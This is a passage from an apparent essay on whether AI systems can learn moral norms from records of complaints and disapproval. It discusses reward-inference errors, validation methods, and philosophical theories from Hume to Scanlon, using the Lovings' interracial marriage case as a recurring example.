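The framework helps only if its assumptions about people are roughly right, and a program with wrong assumptions can become very sure of a false conclusion. In the queue example, suppose that either everybody minds or nobody does, that five bystanders stay silent, and that the true cost of speaking up is 5. Their silence should cut the odds that people mind by a little under half. A program that puts the cost at 1 would divide those odds by about 8,700.

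The program can also be wrong about which options people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She never notices the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, most such mistakes did not change what the robot would do, but a few were very harmful, and the worst kind led it to infer the opposite of the truth. Similarly, if a passenger doesn't complain because she doesn't know that the railway company has a complaints office, a program that assumes she considered writing and decided against it will infer that she was content.

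How worrying this is depends on whether a small error in the program's model of a person can cause a large error in the values it infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. But their proof relies on a person who departs from the model in exactly the actions the program observes, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove that the expected error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided (roughly) that an action which becomes less attractive as a value changes does not become attractive again as the value changes further.

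A raw complaint count fails that condition because complaints first rise and then fall as a norm grows stronger. The problem mostly goes away if the program models breaches and objections separately, since a stronger norm should make people more likely to object to any given breach. The four steps are therefore worth writing out even when their numbers are rough guesses.

### Checking against the world

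The safest way to find such mistakes is to compare the program's answers with evidence that did not come from complaints. Strimling, Eriksson and their colleagues have compared language models with surveys of norms for everyday conduct. They did not test a correction for complaints, but a researcher could use the same surveys to test one.

Surveys measure whether people mind a breach, and staged breaches can show how often people notice one and complain about it. A researcher could repeat Milgram's queue-jumping experiment, pushing into 100 queues and then asking one bystander in each what happened. If 80 noticed, 40 of those minded and 20 of those complained, the researcher would have estimates for every step after the act. People may misremember or give a polite answer, and researchers can't ethically stage serious wrongs, so this would work best for manners.

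City inspections work something like a survey. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million complaints to New York's 311 line, covering 139 kinds of problem, with about a million inspections covering only five. Their model learned how complaints relate to real conditions where it had both complaints and inspections, and applied that relation where it had only complaints. On real data, its predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' ratings as predictions from complaints alone did. They were also better than predictions from inspections alone, especially where inspections were scarce. So the complaints were useful, but mostly when inspections were used to interpret them.

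The same design should work for norms. A developer could survey people's disapproval of a few hundred practices, learn how complaints relate to it, and estimate disapproval of thousands of others. Balachandar and colleagues left out inspections triggered by complaints, because those would have brought the complainants' bias into the check. The developer would likewise have to choose the surveyed practices at random, including some that nobody has complained about.

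### Letting complaints choose the questions

A more modest plan is to use complaints only to decide what to ask. If several people object to eating on trains, the developer asks a representative sample of passengers about it, and the program learns from their answers.

This approach requires much less of the record. One complaint is enough to raise a question, so it doesn't matter much that some people complain a hundred times as often as others. A false alarm adds only one unnecessary question to the survey. The café owner who wants passengers to eat before they board can get the subject onto the survey, but he can't decide the result. The survey can also include questions about whether it would be wrong *not* to do something, which would identify duties that seldom appear in complaints.

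Complaints can also point to groups that need attention. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. Suppose women are 40% of a railway's passengers but file 70% of its harassment reports, which is 1.75 times their share. If the proportion of incidents that women report is at most 1.25 times the proportion for all passengers, then women are harassed at least 1.4 times as often as the average passenger (1.75 / 1.25). If it could be twice the proportion for all passengers, that minimum drops to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that women are harassed more than average. Dai and colleagues say that reporting rates can't be estimated directly from the reports, so the result needs investigation before anyone relies on it. In tests on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects,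 their method identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem.

The test works in only one direction, because a group that is badly treated and afraid to complain will not stand out. Some questions therefore have to be chosen another way, such as at random or from research on who stays silent. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that when feedback is biased on a hidden subset of cases, a learner that can identify those cases can concentrate its questions there. Studies of who drops out before making a claim could roughly indicate where complaints are least reliable.

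Some surveys will find no shared norm. In the neighbourhood divided over street music, a program should report the split instead of adopting the view of whoever calls 311. The complaints would still show that the question needs an answer, and the residents may want a rule, but they would have to decide on it themselves. They could meet, hear from the musicians and from the people who have to get up at five, and perhaps agree that the music stops at ten.

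## Does disapproval show what is wrong, or only what is disapproved of?

In 1958 someone told the sheriff of Caroline County, Virginia, that Richard Loving, a white man, was living with Mildred Loving, a Black woman. They had married in Washington, D.C., because Virginia banned interracial marriage. The sheriff arrested them in their bedroom at night, and a judge suspended their prison sentences on condition that they leave the state. In 1963 Mildred Loving wrote to the US attorney general asking for help. Her letter led to the case in which the Supreme Court overturned all bans on interracial marriage in 1967.

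The tip and the letter were opposing complaints. Even with complete and accurate data on what every American thought of marriages like the Lovings', a program that followed the majority would have classified those marriages as wrong, in line with the tip. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), only 4% of American adults approved of marriages between Black and white people in 1958, and 20% in 1968. Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that more people disapproved than approved until 1983. Approval did not pass 50% until 1997, and reached 94% in 2021.

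If an act is wrong just because most people disapprove of it, then these marriages were wrong in 1958 and became acceptable some time in the 1980s or 1990s. Hardly anybody would now say that. The usual view is that most people in 1958 were mistaken.

Correcting the record for the people missing from it would not have produced majority approval. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults approved, compared with 17% of white adults. If a developer had given the two groups equal weight, measured approval would have risen from 20% to only about 37%.

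Objections also stay in the record after people have stopped making them. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a machine trained on children's stories from even ten years ago may learn outdated norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that a system trained to use judgement should in principle cope better with change than one that follows fixed rules. That seems right, but a system that had learned its judgement from Americans in 1958 would probably have disapproved of the Lovings' interracial marriage, as most Americans then did.

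### Theories that start from reactions

Some philosophers think morality depends on people's reactions, which would make a record of disapproval more than a list of opinions. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that an observer who examines a murder finds motives, decisions and a death, but discovers its wrongness only by noticing their own disapproval. His view explains why moral judgements move people to act, which plain facts often don't.

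Hume thought people correct their moral reactions by trying to judge from a point of view that others could share. They feel more strongly about a wrong done nearby than about the same wrong done far away or long ago, but they allow for this, much as they know that a distant tower isn't really small.

Adam Smith developed this idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He held that people judge conduct by imagining how it would look to an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake. At the ticket office, this spectator would ignore the woman's dislike of the man who pushed in and know whether he was rushing to a hospital. Smith also distinguished being blamed from deserving blame, so on his view a whole crowd can blame someone who has done nothing wrong.

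Even an unbiased record would not give a program the impartial spectator's opinion, because a sample can represent everyone's reactions accurately when those reactions are unfair. A program could get closer by giving more weight to people who know the facts and have nothing to gain, or by asking people whether they would accept the same rule if it applied to them.

Those checks might not have been enough in 1958. Most people who disapproved of the Lovings' marriage had never met them and gained nothing from their arrest. Virginia even argued in court that its law was fair because it punished the white spouse and the Black spouse equally. Smith knew that custom can distort the judgement of people with no personal stake. His example was the ancient Greek practice of leaving unwanted babies to die, which Plato and Aristotle defended.

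P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) concerns how people hold one another responsible. People resent ill will or indifference towards themselves, feel indignant on behalf of others and feel guilty about their own conduct. Strawson called these responses *reactive attitudes*. They depend on the circumstances. The woman in the queue will stop resenting the man if she learns that somebody shoved him forward, and she would not resent a toddler who wandered in. Strawson thought people could not give up these attitudes altogether and still have ordinary human relationships, and he concluded that the practice as a whole needs no outside justification.

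If Strawson is right, a program that ignored resentment would miss much of what people mean by responsibility. A program could also learn a lot from the excuses people accept. But the Lovings were adults who chose to marry, so they had no excuse of the kind he describes, and their neighbours' resentment would have met his conditions. His account helps to explain when people blame someone for ignoring a demand, but it is much less help in deciding which demands they are entitled to make.

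### When a reaction fits

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson also base some values on emotions, but they separate having an emotion from having good reason for it. Olson (2023), reviewing their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains that they consider something disgusting if disgust is a *fitting* response to it, whether or not anyone feels disgust. Yao (2024) describes the condition as sufficient reason for a suitably placed person to feel disgust. On this view, the disgust that millions of Americans felt at interracial marriage does not show that it was disgusting.

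Whether an emotion fits also differs from whether it is good to have. D'Arms and Jacobson say that a racist joke can be funny even though it is wrong to laugh at it. They also discuss a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. His guilt does not fit, because he did nothing wrong, but people would think less of him if he felt none. They call it the *moralistic fallacy* to argue that because an emotion would be wrong to feel, it does not fit.

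Some reasons for an emotion have nothing to do with its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* calls this the *wrong kind of reason* problem and gives incentives and sanctions as examples. If a railway company paid passengers to feel outraged by queue-jumping, the passengers would have a reason to feel outraged, but queue-jumping would be no worse than before.

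D'Arms and Jacobson argue that even perfect knowledge of which emotions are fitting would not settle what is wrong. Their example is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can reach Troy. Even if he morally ought to have done this, they argue, his guilt would be fitting because he betrayed her. Olson replies that the betrayal was wrong in one respect even if the act was right overall, which would restore the link between guilt and wrongness. On either view, a program that detected justified guilt would still need to weigh it against other considerations to determine whether the act was wrong overall.

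The harder problem is how anyone could tell which reactions fit. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger by pointing to a human concern with what people do and why. They say this concern is *deep*, because people could give it up only with great sacrifice, if at all, and *wide*, because it supports many different commitments. A program might be able to estimate how deep and wide a concern is from a large record. But Olson points out that hostility to outsiders also seems deep and wide. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can discredit some human tendencies, presumably including this one. Olson then asks why reflection could not discredit anger too, and concludes that their account of how people know which reactions fit remains obscure.

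### Can disgust justify a law?

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended, by 12 votes to 1, that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. In *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959), the English judge Lord Devlin objected to the committee's reasoning. He argued that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, so it may use the law to protect either.

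Lawmakers then have to find out what the shared morality is. Devlin's test was the "man in the jury box". An act is immoral for the law's purposes if any 12 people drawn at random could be expected to condemn it unanimously after discussing it. He thought a majority's dislike of a practice was not enough. He took genuine, deeply felt disgust as a good sign that a practice had reached the limits of tolerance, but people also had to judge, calmly, that it injured society. He described "intolerance, indignation, and disgust" as the forces behind the moral law.

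Devlin's argument is probably the best case for letting a record of outrage decide what a society forbids. He did not rely on passing moods, and his requirement of unanimity gives small minorities some protection.

Unanimity is a weak safeguard when nearly everybody shares the same prejudice. In Gallup's polls, 4% of adults approved of interracial marriage in 1958, so a jury of 12 drawn at random would have had a 61% chance of including nobody who approved. By 1968, 20% approved, and that chance had fallen to 7%. The calculation is a rough guide to how a jury would have decided, because some of those who did not approve may have had no opinion, and discussion could have changed minds. Devlin's test also required a judgement that the practice was harmful, which the polls did not cover.

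The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He distinguished *positive morality*, which a group accepts and shares, from *critical morality*, the general principles that people use to judge a group's institutions, including its positive morality. One of his examples was societies that condemn and legally punish relationships between white and Black people. He wrote that the existence of this practice leaves open whether those societies should follow it.

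Hart also noticed that Devlin relied on critical morality himself. Devlin offered the claim that a society may protect its morality as a principle any reasonable person should accept, not just as something the English happened to believe. Hart doubted the principle, since it might be better if a society devoted mainly to persecuting a minority ceased to exist.

Devlin accepted that the limits of tolerance shift from one generation to the next, but was willing to assume that a society's moral judgements stay good for that society. The American case fits this assumption badly. Gallup asked whether people approved of interracial marriage, not whether they would tolerate it, and American society survived when most people changed their answer. Devlin could still say that Americans had replaced one shared morality with another, but then the disgust that marked the old limit of tolerance was a poor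 guide to what the society needed to survive.

Even where a group's feelings are a sound guide, enforcing them as they emerge can be unfair. In 1961 Britain's highest court upheld a man's conviction for "conspiracy to corrupt public morals" after he published a directory of prostitutes. Hart objected that almost any joint activity could now be criminal if a jury later thought it immoral, so nobody could know the law in advance. A machine that penalised people under norms it had inferred from the latest complaints would create the same problem.

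Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, connects this dispute with a recent revival of legal moralism, the view that the law may punish immorality as such. Hart's distinction would still apply to a learner that accepted either side's view of the law. A record of disapproval describes positive morality, and a critic of that morality needs some other standard.

### Is anger a good witness?

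The philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrusts anger even when it responds to a real wrong. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she argues that anger normally includes a wish for payback. Either the angry person believes that making the offender suffer will undo the harm, which is false, or they want to lower the offender's status, which is morally suspect. Roux (2025) explains in *Calm down, you'll make it worse* that Nussbaum makes an exception for *Transition-Anger*, which is closer to compassionate hope and aims to improve things.

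Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, answers that anger need not include a wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain she caused, without wanting her to suffer a broken leg. Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating beauty. A person who knew about every injustice and always acted correctly, but felt nothing, would be missing something. An angry person also invites others to recognise the wrong.

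For her, anger about an act is *apt* only if it meets several conditions:

- The act really was a moral violation.
- The angry person knows about it.
- They are angry because of it, and not for some other reason.
- Their anger is in proportion to it.

A program could check most of these conditions, at least roughly. It could look for signs that a complainant knew what had happened, check whether they complain about everything a particular person does, and compare their anger with what others feel about similar acts. But the first condition is that the act is wrong, which is what the program is meant to find out. It cannot use the aptness of anger to discover this, because it would have to establish that the act is wrong before it could classify the anger as apt.

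In Srinivasan and Law (2026), also titled *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan stresses that not all anger is apt. She gives the example of voters who are angry about real economic insecurity but blame migrants for it. A complaint like theirs can be good evidence that somebody is suffering but poor evidence of who is at fault.

Whether anger helps the person who feels it is a separate matter. In a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, the conservative writer William F. Buckley warned the novelist James Baldwin that Black Americans' anger would do them no good. Srinivasan replies that anger can make things worse and still be apt, and that having to choose between apt anger and avoiding that harm is itself an injustice. In *Aptness Isn't Enough*, Paytas (2022) argues that accurately perceiving wrongdoing does not show that people should be angry.

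A learner does not have to settle whether angry people would be better off calm, because an angry complaint can describe a wrong accurately either way. A developer who filtered out furious messages as toxic might therefore discard some of the best evidence. It would also be a mistake to treat calm complaints as minor. A program that scored wrongs by how angry the objections were would have underrated the one Mildred Loving described when she wrote to ask for help.

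### Wrongs that nobody can name yet

Some people suffer a wrong that their society has no word for. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly groped and harassed her until she left her job. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had resigned. She could not find a way to explain it and said her reasons were personal. The office refused her claim.

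In 1975 Wood and other women met to compare experiences and found that many had similar stories. They settled on the term "sexual harassment". Before then, Wood's society had lacked the shared concepts she needed to make sense of her experience, partly because women had too little say in forming them. Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice*.

Wood knew that something was badly wrong, and she objected as well as she could. But the entry on her form read like a private matter, so even an unbiased record of what people said would have misled a program about her case. People who heard her might have called the professor's conduct flirting, and disapproved of it only as much as they disapproved of flirting.

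A program that read many such files might have detected that women often left the same offices citing vague personal reasons. That could have prompted an investigator to ask them more. But the program could not have established by itself that the women had been wronged, which they did by talking to one another and then persuading other people.

### Rules that seem to have no point

Many norms concern conduct that hurts nobody. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule *important* if following it directly benefits someone else, as with speed limits, and *silly* if it does not, as with most dress codes. They stress that silly rules can matter enormously to the people who follow them.

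The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, smoke every part including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A program designed only to optimise hunting would drop most of this work. But others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. Their disapproval shows that there is a norm about how to make arrows, which could not be inferred from the arrows' usefulness.

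Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to ask why groups would keep silly rules. In their model, each member must decide whether to stay in a group without knowing how many others punish breaches. Staying benefits the member only if more than half do. Every encounter that involves a rule, silly or important, gives the member more evidence of how many others punish.

Silly rules helped a sound group survive when its members briefly lost confidence in it, provided that upholding the rules was a small burden. With 90% of encounters involving silly rules, about 75% of groups lasted 250 time steps, keeping about 50 of their 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When most members really had stopped punishing, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, so their members spent less time in a bad group. But silly rules made groups collapse when upholding them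 was a heavy burden and members were already confident in one another.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another possible benefit. Eight agents collected berries, and one colour was poisonous. Berries were normally worth four points each, but 100 steps after eating a poisonous one, an agent began to get only one point per berry. This delay made the cause so hard to identify that agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

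In a second version, eating the poisonous berry marked the agent, and others earned points for punishing marked agents. The agents then learned to avoid the poison. In a third version, the same taboo also covered a harmless berry. This gave agents more practice at punishing, and they learned to avoid the poison faster. In three of ten stages of training, their total reward was significantly higher than in the second version, or in two stages after a correction for multiple tests. The gain appeared only in the middle of training.

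These results show how a pointless rule could help a group, but they do not show that real ones do. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), acknowledges that the researchers supplied the taboos rather than having the agents invent or choose them.

In this world, a program could not distinguish the two taboos from sanctions alone, because agents earn the same reward for punishing either breach. Even a complete log of punishments would not show which berry was poisonous. The program would have to look at what happened to the agents that ate each one.

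Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that a program could make if it ignored this difference. It might expect important rules to vary between societies as freely as dress codes do. It might also treat every rule as equally important, which works until following them all means giving up too much. For example, a robot carrying an injured person out of a temple should not stop to take off the person's shoes.

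The label "silly" can also mislead. By this definition, Virginia's ban on interracial marriage was a silly rule because nobody else gained directly when a couple obeyed it, even though it was extremely harmful to the couples. The definition includes what a rule does for others but leaves out the burden on the people who have to follow it. That burden can be small, as when an arrow-maker gives up some time and a choice of feathers, but Virginia's ban forced the Lovings to give up their marriage or their home.

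### What a learner may conclude

What a program can infer about right conduct from an unbiased record depends on what makes an act wrong, and theories disagree about that.

| Theory | An act is wrong if | What the record would supply | What the program would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | The group disapproves of it | The answer, for that group at that time | A way to decide which group counts |
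| Smith's spectator | An informed and impartial observer would disapprove | The reactions of real observers | The facts, and a correction for self-interest and custom |
| Fitting attitudes | Disapproval of it is fitting | Reactions that might fit | A standard of fit |
| Contractualism | It breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject | People's objections and their reasons | A way to compare what each person stands to lose |
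| Utilitarianism | Another act would have produced more well-being | Some harms, as complainants describe them | Evidence about everyone affected |

Only if relativism is true can the program learn what is wrong directly from recorded disapproval, and even then it has to choose which group's disapproval counts. In Gallup's 1968 figures, most non-white adults approved of interracial marriages like the Lovings', but few white adults did, and the Lovings had one spouse from each group.

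Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also makes complaints central, but it compares the reasons behind them instead of counting the people who make them. The person who tipped off the sheriff stood to lose very little if the Lovings stayed married, while the Lovings stood to lose their home. The Lovings' complaint would win even if 96% of the country took the other side. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems treat rules as stored results of agreements that people would reach, and return to the reasoning behind them when circumstances change. An "emergency vehicles only" sign, for example, may no longer matter once the emergency is over. A program would still have to judge which objections are reasonable, which it could not do from a record of who objected.

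Another defense of the majority treats disapproval as evidence of a wrong that exists independently of it. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that groups can be far more reliable than their members. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each person's chance is 40%, the majority in the larger group is wrong about 98% of the time. But opinions that share a source count as one, like ten copies of a form letter. Americans in 1958 had mostly grown up with segregation or its assumptions, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges would have been.

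A program can report with confidence that people object to an act, but it needs further grounds to call the act wrong. Disapproval is stronger evidence of wrongness when people can point to a harm that others can check, when they still object after learning the facts, and when those who would have to obey the rule also accept it. Disapproval of assault easily meets all three conditions, since even people who hit others rarely want to be hit. Disapproval of interracial marriage failed the third, because the people kept apart by the ban were asking to marry.
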